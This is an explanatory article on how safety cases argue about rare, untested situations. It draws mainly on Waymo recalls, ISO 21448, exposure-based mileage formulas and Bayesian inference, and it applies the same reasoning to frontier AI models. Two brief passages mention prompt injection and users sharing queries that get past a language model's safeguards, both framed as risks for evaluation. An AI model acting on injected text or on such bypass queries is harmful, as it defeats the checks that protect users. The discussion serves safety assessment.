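# How safety cases argue about rare situations that no test has sampled

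## Safety cases and the situations no test has sampled

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, driverless cars and, more recently, the most capable AI models. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and nobody was hurt.

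Any safety case for that car had to include a claim about flooded roads that held even for floods no Waymo car had encountered. The subject here is how to argue from tested situations to untested ones, for both cars and AI models.

### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted them later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave the company to show how it meets that goal. The United Nations rules for automated driving take this approach. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft had requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" but no numerical performance thresholds. Without such thresholds, the manufacturer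 has to argue that its system meets the requirements.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual parts of a safety case, which are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the car does not enter water too deep to cross". Evidence establishes the facts, through sources such as test results, simulation runs and records from the road. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The coverage argument is the step from what engineers tested to what they did not. In the flood example, the evidence might be 200 runs at flooded lanes, and the coverage argument would have to explain why we can infer anything about the next lane from those 200.

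A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues object to a published template for AI models that puts evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no such argument. A reader can see that the tests went well but not why those results are enough to establish the claim.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false or its evidence insufficient. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A car in a creek is a rebutting defeater for the claim about deep water. If a simulator were found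 to draw every puddle as a flat grey surface, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the claim might still be true but the simulated runs would no longer do much to support it.

In the method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes, safety case writers collect evidence for and against each defeater they find. They can drop a defeater if the evidence refutes it, but must change the argument or the system if the evidence sustains it. They may also accept some defeaters as residual doubts. Until they have dealt with every defeater, the case is incomplete and its main claim is unsupported.

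The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, hours) for which the maker designed an automated vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on approving fully automated vehicles, defines it similarly. The domain can change quickly. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooded, higher-speed roads. This was its interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles in the recall. A scenario is a described sequence of events on the road, with parameters such as speeds and distances that engineers can vary. For example, a car cuts in from the left at a given speed and distance.

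A rare configuration is a combination of conditions that seldom occurs and appears in no test, though each condition may be ordinary. For example, rain and 40 mph roads are both ordinary, but deep water across the lane of a 40 mph road is less common.

### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose that 12 conditions matter to a driving system: rainfall, light, road surface, the speed of the car ahead and so on. Suppose also that five values are enough to describe each of them. The number of combinations is then 5 multiplied by itself 12 times:

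5¹² = 244,140,625

Twelve conditions with five possible values each produce about 244 million combinations. A computer running one simulated test per second, nonstop, would need about 7.7 years to test them all. On a test track, at ten minutes per test, it would take more than 4,600 years. Adding a thirteenth condition would multiply these times by five, and real conditions can take more than five values.

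The count overstates the problem, because many combinations cannot occur (fresh snow at 35 degrees, for example) and many others differ in ways that don't affect the car. But even if engineers could discard 99% of them, about 2.4 million would remain. Engineers would also have to judge which differences matter, and that judgement is part of the coverage argument and can be wrong.

Perhaps, then, the untested combinations are so rare that they hardly matter? For one car on one trip this is nearly true. Take a failure that happens once in a million uses. The chance that it shows up at least once in 10,000 independent tests is

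1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%, so 99 test campaigns out of 100 would end without a trace of it. In a billion uses the same failure should happen about 1,000 times.

Real fleets are large enough for rare failures to matter. Waymo had 4,488 cars at the end of November 2026, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). If each car made 20 trips a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would make about 33 million trips a year, and a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per trip would happen about 33 times.

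There may also be so many such failures that together they are not rare. If there are 1,000 different ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per use, one of them will occur about once in every 1,000 uses. Yet 10,000 tests would reveal only about ten of them on average, and repairing all ten would remove about 1% of the risk.

Estimates of rarity can also be wrong because conditions can occur together. Suppose heavy rain falls in one hour out of 100 and a road floods in one hour out of 10,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives one hour in a million for heavy rain and a flood at once. But if the road floods only when it rains hard, both happen in one hour out of 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent, and weather, traffic and human behaviour seldom are.

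### Three kinds of untested situation

Situations can be missing from the tests for different reasons, and the reason affects what an argument can do about them.

Some rare situations are new combinations of known conditions. On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. The truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes this as a rare scenario, which is fair because tow trucks, pickups and turn lanes are all familiar but this arrangement of them was not. The second collision is more instructive because it shows how a shared prediction error could make one car after another hit the same obstacle, whereas two human drivers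 might have made different guesses about the pickup. The San Antonio flood also seems to belong to this group, since Waymo's description of the defect combines a flooded lane with a higher-speed road.

Testing more combinations of listed conditions does not help when the relevant condition is missing from the list. Lee and colleagues mention prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a language model then takes as an instruction, among the unexpected behaviours that emerge only under tests resembling real deployment. A developer whose list covered topics, languages and rude users could have tested every combination and never come across it. Unlisted conditions also complicate the rule that a team must resolve all defeaters, because nobody can write a separate defeater for a condition nobody has thought of. The team can only enter a general one, "our list is incomplete", and then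 either argue that little is missing or accept the doubt and try to estimate its size.

*A known situation at an unseen scale.* A car can respond sensibly to a dark traffic signal, perhaps by stopping and waiting, and pass every test of that response. During an area-wide blackout in San Francisco, many signals went dark together, and some of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Smart Cities Dive reported that Representative Lori Trahan raised the episode at a hearing. One stopped car is a nuisance, but several in the same streets can hold up an ambulance, and a test with a single car and a single signal would not reveal this.

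### Three fields that face the problem

ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard known as SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failures of electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 covers the harm a vehicle can do when nothing has broken, because the technology has limits or because people misuse it, as Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues explain in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working as built. Engineers who apply the standard sort scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The manufacturer and its suppliers do the work and write the argument. Their own safety assessors read it, and the authority that approves the vehicle may read it too.

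Scenario-based validation assures the behaviour of a whole automated driving system inside its operational design domain by testing it on scenarios in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The two fields overlap, and one manufacturer will often draw on both. The manufacturer again writes the case, but its readers vary by jurisdiction. In the EU, an approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's documents, which must cover ordinary traffic, component failures and "critical scenarios", including unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that California adopted rules in April 2026 requiring a company to submit a safety case to obtain a permit. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports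 that the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules centred on a safety case in June. One part of that package, a draft regulation on approving such vehicles, was not yet in force in December, because the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object. A safety case may also have no outside reader. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained at the same congressional hearing that the draft federal bill did not require companies to submit theirs routinely to the regulator.

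Safety cases for frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) argue that a developer can release or use a model without unacceptable harm, especially catastrophic harm. The developer writes the case, often basing it on an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024. Who should read the cases is less settled. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case and that a registry keep the approved versions.

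Rare situations are harder to enumerate for a general-purpose AI model than for a road vehicle. A vehicle's maker can list the roads and weather it is designed for, called its operational design domain, and can shrink that list. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, so its developer has no comparable list to start from. The model may also change while others rely on it, because a company that builds on another firm's model does not control the updates. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers tend to argue for safety once the model exists, from tests that found nothing wrong, whereas safety engineers expect the case to develop alongside the design from the start. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, where a good test result is only one part of an argument that also covers years of design decisions.

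People in these fields base their arguments about untested situations on long use without failure, the causes of hazardous behaviour, coverage of scenarios, the system's inability to cause harm, extrapolation from measured risk, and fallback behaviour together with monitoring after release.

### When an incident counts against an argument

Incidents are the best check on such arguments, but only with a fixed rule for interpreting them. Without one, a critic can call every accident a refutation, and a company can dismiss every accident as a fluke. Each argument rests on premises and claims a bound, which is the highest rate of failure or harm it allows. The argument fails if an incident contradicts a premise or the bound. It survives if the incident is relevant to at least one of them but contradicts none. An incident that is relevant to none of them does not test the argument.

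The San Antonio flood can produce all three verdicts, depending on the argument. If an argument's only premise about water is that the car's sensors will detect a flood, it survives, because the sensors detected this one. If an argument has the premise that the car will stop once it has detected water it may not be able to cross, it fails on this single event, even though nobody was hurt. An argument about how the car treats pedestrians at crossings is unaffected.

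Judging a bound on a rate takes more care, because one event rarely contradicts it outright. Suppose the claim is at most one loss of control per 100 million miles. If the first loss comes within the first million miles, either the claim is wrong or something with a chance of about 1% has happened, and it is reasonable to conclude that the argument has failed. One loss in 300 million miles would be well within the bound.

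The safety argument should be judged as it stood on the day of the incident. Waymo's decision to narrow its operational design domain was a sensible precaution, and an argument for the narrower domain may well be sound, but that does not make an argument for the wider one sound. Cieslik and colleagues found companies reluctant to share their safety cases, so the premise often has to come from what a company said in public or from what any argument of that type would need. In the latter case, the verdict applies to the type of argument, and the company's unpublished case may have been more careful.

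## Arguing from long use without failure

The most direct argument about untested situations relies on a long record of use without failure. If a company runs its cars on a random sample of the trips they will later make, rare configurations will turn up in the sample about as often as they will in service, including those no engineer thought of. Because every failure counts, whatever its cause, a long enough record without failure puts an upper bound on the total failure rate, and nobody has to list or sort through the 244 million combinations in the earlier example.

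This is an advantage over arguments that start from a catalogue of scenarios or causes. Random use also weights each situation by how often it occurs. A failure in a common situation will show up early, while one that happens once in a billion miles will probably stay hidden but adds little to the total failure rate. However, the argument needs a very large amount of use.

### The exposure formula

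Suppose that failures happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The number of failures in τ miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, and the chance of seeing none is

P(no failures) = e^(−λτ)

Now let λ be the highest acceptable rate. A car with a worse rate has an even smaller chance of a clean record. The assessor chooses a small number α, the greatest tolerable chance of passing a car that is too dangerous, and sets e^(−λτ) equal to it. Solving for τ gives

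required exposure = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. If the acceptable rate is one fatality per 100 million miles, close to the rate for American drivers, the car must drive about 300 million miles without a fatality.

A test can also allow one failure. If m is the expected number of failures, the chance of at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 0.05 when m is about 4.74. The car then needs to drive about 474 million miles with no more than one fatality. Testers have to decide in advance whether to allow a failure. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

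"95% confidence" here means that if the car's true rate were above the limit, there would have been at most a 5% chance of a clean record this long. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

A clean record is also hard to achieve. A car with exactly the acceptable rate would pass the 300-million-mile test only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and a car ten times as safe 74%. A company is therefore likely to pass only if its car is far safer than required.

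### What the formula assumes

The miles in the test must be representative of the miles in service. If a company keeps its cars in the depot during storms, its record supports a claim about fair weather only. Planners can set quotas for different conditions, as in the example plan in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current ISO 21448. Half of that plan's driving is by day, 65% is in dry, clear weather and 5% is in heavy rain. Such quotas match the test to service only in the conditions they name, so the share of flooded roads still depends on the routes the test drivers happen to take.

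The system must also stay the same, since miles driven with old software are evidence about the old software.

Finally, failures must be independent. Suppose that the total rate is exactly at the limit of one per 100 million miles, but failures come ten at a time, as they might when a blackout stops many cars at once. A group of ten then occurs once per billion miles, and the fleet has a 74% chance of covering 300 million miles without a failure and so passing. If failures were independent, that chance would be about 5%.

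Even when all these premises hold, the bound is only an average. Imagine a car that meets a flooded lane once per billion miles, always drives in and never fails otherwise. Its total failure rate is a tenth of the limit, so the claim about the total is true, yet the car fails in every flood. For this reason, ISO 21448 does not rely on the average alone. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for particular road users. That requirement covers only known scenarios, so a flood that nobody has thought of would still be subject only to the average.

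### Why testing before release takes too long

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone could not establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. For example, Putze and colleagues cite commercial aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions of less than one per billion hours. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft.

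Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They concluded that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles (Fortune, 2016).

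The length of the test depends heavily on the harm. Fortune reported 2.29 million road injuries in the United States in 2013, against about 3 trillion miles of driving, or one injury per 1.3 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a test fleet's injury rate is no higher takes about 3.9 million injury-free miles, which a fleet can manage. The method works reasonably well for common harms but badly for the rare, severe ones that a safety case most needs to address.

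Fleets have also grown. One of the RAND report's larger figures is 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars driving day and night would need about 400 years to cover. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, a contributor asked why there should be only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years.

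Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars is between the two. If each car drove 150 miles a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would cover 300 million miles in about 15 months. This weakens the claim that nobody can ever gather the evidence, but Kalra and Paddock were mainly concerned with proof before release, and they are still right about that. The cars would be driving on public roads, with passengers, for those 15 months before anyone had shown that the car met the limit. Waymo would also have to keep its software unchanged for the whole period.

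### The emergency-braking example in ISO 21448

Annex C of ISO 21448 applies the formula to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the system predicts a collision. Betschinske and colleagues set out the example step by step. The hazardous behaviour is braking for an obstacle that is not there, because the car behind may hit the braking car.

The benchmark is the rate of rear-end collisions that human drivers already cause. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions that year to get the average distance between collisions. The acceptance criterion is that unintended braking must happen, on average, no more than once in that distance. Engineers can make the criterion stricter with a safety factor, and can also correct for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake. They then use the exposure formula to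 calculate the validation target.

Suppose drivers in one country cover 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 5 million km. With a safety factor of two, the system may brake without cause at most once in 10 million km. To show this with 95% confidence, the test fleet must drive 30 million km without any unintended braking. If the system does brake unintentionally, it fails the test, and the engineers may have to change it and start a new test, depending on how severe the event could have been. According to the 2019 document, the additional driving after an early failure may exceed the original target.

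ISO 21448 does not set a confidence level, although the required distance depends heavily on it. The 2019 text notes that at 63% confidence the distance is the inverse of the acceptable rate, or 10 million km here. Raising the confidence to 99% makes the distance 4.6 times as long. At 63%, a system exactly at the acceptable rate would pass 37% of the time, so passing is weak evidence for a safety case.

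The benchmark is also open to dispute. It is strict in one way, because most unintended braking causes no collision. But it implicitly assumes that the system prevents every rear-end collision that humans cause, and Betschinske and colleagues note that real systems typically do not.

### Splitting harm into factors

If most unintended braking is harmless, a test that counts every instance as a collision is longer than necessary. The 2019 document estimates the harmful share by simulating two cars moving at the same speed when the front one brakes for no reason. The simulation randomly varies the following driver's reaction time and the gap between the cars. The share of runs that end in a crash shows how many instances of unintended braking amount to one collision.

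Annex C of the 2022 standard generalises this idea:

acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

Exposure means that the circumstances allow harm, such as when a car is close behind. The controllability factor, P(no control), is the chance that nobody then prevents the harm. Severity is the chance that the result is bad enough to count.

If each of the three probabilities is 0.1, only one hazardous behaviour in 1,000 causes harm of the relevant kind. A limit of one such harm per 100 million miles then allows one hazardous behaviour per 100,000 miles. The required road test falls from 300 million miles to 300,000, which a company could drive in a few weeks.

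The reduction in testing depends entirely on three probabilities, and modest errors in them multiply. If each probability were actually 0.2, their product would be 0.008 instead of 0.001, and the test would need to be eight times as long.

Putze and colleagues make three objections to the way the standard uses these factors:

- Each probability has to take account of everything before it in the chain. On ice, the driver behind is less likely to stop in time and may also hit harder, so multiplying figures measured separately on dry roads can give too low a risk.
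- The equation covers one hazardous behaviour, but several can lead to the same injury. In their example, sheets of ice fall from a truck. A car may be hit because it kept too short a distance or because it swerved badly, and the risk calculation has to add up both routes.
- The standard's example treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although the system itself can change them. A car that prefers motorways will meet more trucks than the drivers in the statistics did.

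Engineers can still split the risk, but these objections mean they need evidence for each factor. In the slides *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Putze suggests possible sources for some of it. For example, traffic data can supply the exposure factor, and proving grounds and simulation can show how often the system misbehaves once a triggering condition is present.

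Rare configurations pose a further problem, because engineers estimate the three factors from situations they know about. All three could be close to 1 in a situation nobody listed, such as a car carrying a passenger into deep water. The original argument covered such cases because it counted harm directly, whatever its cause. An argument that instead counts a chosen hazardous behaviour and converts the count into harm depends again on engineers having understood the relevant situations.

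### Ten ways to shorten the test

Splitting the acceptance criterion is one of ten approaches that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed. The team came from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which also funded the work, so they had reason to want a shorter test. They rated each approach, subjectively by their own account, on four criteria: whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what engineers still need before they can apply it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals.

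| Approach | How it would save driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that does no harm | Neglected dependencies between factors |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures a more frequent trigger, then the chance of misbehaviour after it | Chances measured on an older system may not carry over |
| Redundancy | Tests independent channels separately against easier targets | Channels may share a weakness |
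| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller safety factor | Leaves more uncertainty about the risk |
| Sequential testing | Checks the result as data arrive | Error guarantees fail if testers set the thresholds wrongly |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier knowledge as evidence | No standard way to turn that knowledge into numbers |
| High-yield routes | Drives where failures are more likely, then corrects for the choice | No worked-out correction for road tests |
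| Extreme value analysis | Infers the rate of failures from near misses | Results depend on the measure of nearness |
| Virtual road tests | Replays old recordings through the new system | No published, validated way to adapt them to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Runs selected scenarios instead of random miles | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

Betschinske and colleagues found that all ten methods had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. Some of the better-developed methods save little testing. Sequential testing, for example, has well-established mathematics and can spare a team from restarting after every failure. But for it to be shorter than the shortest ordinary test at 99% confidence, the team would have to accept a chance of more than about 92% of rejecting a system that is good enough.

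The paper also predicts that testing will still depend partly on road driving even if scenario-based testing matures. Engineers need data from real roads to find scenarios and check that the collection covers what happens there.

### Counting evidence from before the test

The exposure formula ignores what a car's makers know before its first mile from design reviews, simulations and verified safety subsystems. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the test results then update. When failures are very rare, however, the data do little to correct a badly chosen prior. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that favours no rate over another until there is an accepted method for choosing a better one.

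*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a different solution, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

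For a record without fatalities, the least favourable prior has a simple form. The assessor's 90% sits exactly on the engineering goal, and the remaining 10% sits just above the limit, where a clean record does the least to rule it out. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal, p the limit and c the confidence required after the test, the necessary mileage is approximately

n ≈ ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

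Zhao and colleagues took the human fatality rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. The RAND method requires 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. The conservative method requires 69 million if the prior confidence that the goal has been met is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

The method therefore supports stronger conclusions when there is good evidence from before the test, but it does not supply that evidence. Assessors no longer have to invent a full distribution, which could hide optimistic assumptions, but they still have to defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems. This is reasonable where the subsystem's requirements are complete. If the requirements omit floods,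 a fully verified subsystem may still let the car drive into floodwater.

A single failure sharply increases the mileage that the conservative method requires. For a test with 43 fatalities and a limit 20% below the human rate, Zhao and colleagues found that the method required about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis. The method assumes the worst case, in which a good car would be so safe that a fatality is almost impossible, so each fatality is strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

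In one analysis, a car with 69 million fatality-free miles moves to a new city or gets new software. If the assessor is certain that the new conditions or version are no worse, all the old miles count and the car needs no more. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the original car and place, and the assessor has only a weaker belief that the new conditions or version are no worse.

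Even a conservative calculation can make a safety claim look stronger than the evidence allows if the log leaves out details of a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening without need or by missing a danger. If the log records one failure but not its type, the assessor can regain the lost confidence after enough further successes. If the log does give the type, an assessor who has assumed only that the total failure rate cannot be zero may never regain it. That assumption leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never makes this kind of mistake, in which case one such mistake proves that the monitor is not good. The assessor can avoid this problem by justifying a minimum rate above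 zero for each type of failure.

Companies still have to put cars on the road before the evidence is complete. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, that manages the risk in stages. A company starts with a small deployment, which requires only a modest prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. Each safe period supports a stronger prediction and a larger deployment. This fits the way companies introduce robotaxis, and it is more honest than claiming a lifetime fatality rate on the first day. The first stage still needs a defensible prior.

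### The same formula for a language model

The formula works for a language model too, with queries in place of miles. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 queries and finds no harmful response. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If users then send a billion queries, a failure rate at that limit would produce about 300,000 harmful responses. To lower that number to one, the developer would need to run about 3 billion queries without a harmful response.

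Queries to an AI model cost far less than test miles, and a developer can run many at once, so large samples are easier to collect than they are for cars. A person or an automated system must still judge every response, and if the judge misses harmful ones, the record will show fewer failures than occurred.

The premises are harder to meet. Evaluators usually write test queries themselves, so the queries are not a random sample of what users will send. Some users search for queries that get past the safeguards, so such queries are more common in use than in an ordinary test. When one of these users shares a query that works, thousands of others can repeat it, so failures come in clusters. A developer could instead sample 10,000 real conversations with a released model, and could then fairly claim the bound for that version and those users. But the bound would still be 3 in 10,000, which may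 be tolerable for rude replies but is far too high for help with a biological weapon.

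## How ISO 21448 argues from causes of hazardous behaviour

A record of failure-free miles bounds the total failure rate but does not identify what would cause any particular failure. ISO 21448 uses such records, but much of the work it requires is a search for causes. If engineers know why a car would fail to brake for a lorry, they can draw conclusions about every road where that cause might be present, including roads the car has never driven on.

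### What the standard added to ISO 26262

ISO 21448 covers cases where a car does what its designers specified but is still unsafe. The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults and is based on the assumption that such cases don't arise. ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as a list of road signs that omits an uncommon one. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

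A weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and stops the car. The weakness is that the system is poor at telling objects apart, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign and its surroundings caused the mistake. Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition, for example when a driver switches on a system meant for motorways in a town. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

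### The four areas

The table describes the four areas into which engineers sort scenarios. Most of its entries use the example of a car whose camera can lose sight of a white lorry in low sun.

| Area | Scenarios | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A white lorry at midday, which the camera detects | Keep or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A white lorry in low sun, after engineers have found the problem | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
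| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The same lorry and sun, before anyone has found the problem | Find the scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An odd-shaped load that nobody considered but the car handles well | None |

The lorry is equally dangerous in Areas 2 and 3, which differ only in whether the engineers know about the hazard. A scenario may also be hazardous for one car model and harmless for another, and a software update can move it to a different area.

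The number of scenarios a team has moved out of Area 3 does not show how much the team has reduced risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. A team could find a thousand very rare scenarios and still miss a common one that adds more risk than all of them together.

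### One hazard, clause by clause

A car driving itself on a motorway with a forward camera and a radar might approach a white lorry that has stopped in its lane, with the sun low behind the lorry. Glare could wash out the camera image so that the lorry no longer stands out from the sky, and the car wouldn't brake.

Under clause 6, engineers first list the hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, whatever their cause, such as "does not brake for a stopped vehicle". They consider the glare later. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard, engineers can drop an entry if people can generally control the result or if it does no harm. Hitting a lorry at motorway speed meets neither condition, so they keep the entry and set an acceptance criterion for it.

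Clause 7 covers the search for causes. Engineers can work backwards from the missing braking to the components that could have caused it, and forwards from lists of weather, light and traffic conditions to the components each one could impair. They might find that the camera performs poorly in strong contrast, and that the detection software was trained on very few pictures of pale vehicles against a bright sky. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) carried out such a search for NHTSA in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applying the 2019 version of the standard to a generic motorway system. They listed possible triggering events separately for the camera, the radar, the maps and nine algorithms, and then for the driver's recognition, judgement and actions.

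The duration of a condition can matter as much as its presence. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that one missed detection may do no harm while a series of them on the approach to an obstacle may cause a crash. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop. If the camera would normally detect the lorry at 150 metres, the car can miss it for up to 2.5 seconds and still stop in time, ignoring the system's own reaction time. Glare that blocks detection for half a second would therefore be harmless, but three seconds would cause a collision.

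Clause 8 covers changes to the design. The engineers could fit a better camera, switch the system off when the sun is low ahead, or hand control to the driver. After any change, they return to the specification and repeat the steps, because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, if they make the radar more sensitive to stationary objects, the car may start to brake for bridges and road signs.

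The engineers then test the known scenarios under clause 10, checking sensing, planning and actuation separately before the integrated system. For the lorry, this could mean filming pale and dark trailers with the sun at various heights, feeding late detections to the planning software, testing the brakes, and finally driving the whole car at a dummy lorry. Some known hazardous scenarios may remain, provided their probability meets the validation targets, so the engineers need to know how often cars encounter stopped white lorries in low sun.

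According to *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, the 2026 crash-avoidance protocol of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for rating car safety, also includes sun glare, along with variations in the colour and shape of the target. Manufacturers often use data from public roads to demonstrate performance in such conditions.

### The inference from causes to situations

The coverage argument relies on there being fewer causes than situations. If low sun is one of the five values for light in the earlier example, it appears in a fifth of the 244 million combinations, or about 49 million. A second sensor that detects the lorry in any light would deal with glare in all 49 million, and the engineers would need to test only a small number of them.

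Written out in full, the argument is:

1. In a system without faults, hazardous behaviour occurs only when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency.
2. The engineers have found the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that matter.
3. For each of these, the system responds acceptably wherever the condition occurs, including in situations that nobody has tested.
4. The risk in untested situations is therefore acceptable.

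The first premise is true almost by definition, because ISO defines a functional insufficiency by its contribution to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. The premise therefore provides no evidence about any particular car.

The third premise needs an explanation as well as test results. Radar does not use visible light, so a few successful tests in glare are good evidence about other sun angles. Without such a reason, the same tests would be weak evidence about untested angles. The premise can also fail for an obvious triggering condition such as deep water. In San Antonio, the Waymo car detected the water but kept driving.

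### Two conditions that are harmless apart

Now suppose that the radar software ignores stationary objects, so that the car doesn't brake for every bridge. The radar still tracks a moving lorry that the camera misses in low sun, and the camera still detects a stopped lorry in good light. The car is safe in both cases, but if a lorry has stopped in low sun, both sensors miss it. Engineers who tested glare and stopped lorries separately would not find this failure, because the car would pass both tests.

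ISO 21448 allows for hazardous behaviour that arises from a combination of causes. It uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with weaknesses in other components. Its definition of a triggering condition also allows for several conditions that build up gradually. A team that tests causes only one at a time has therefore done the analysis badly.

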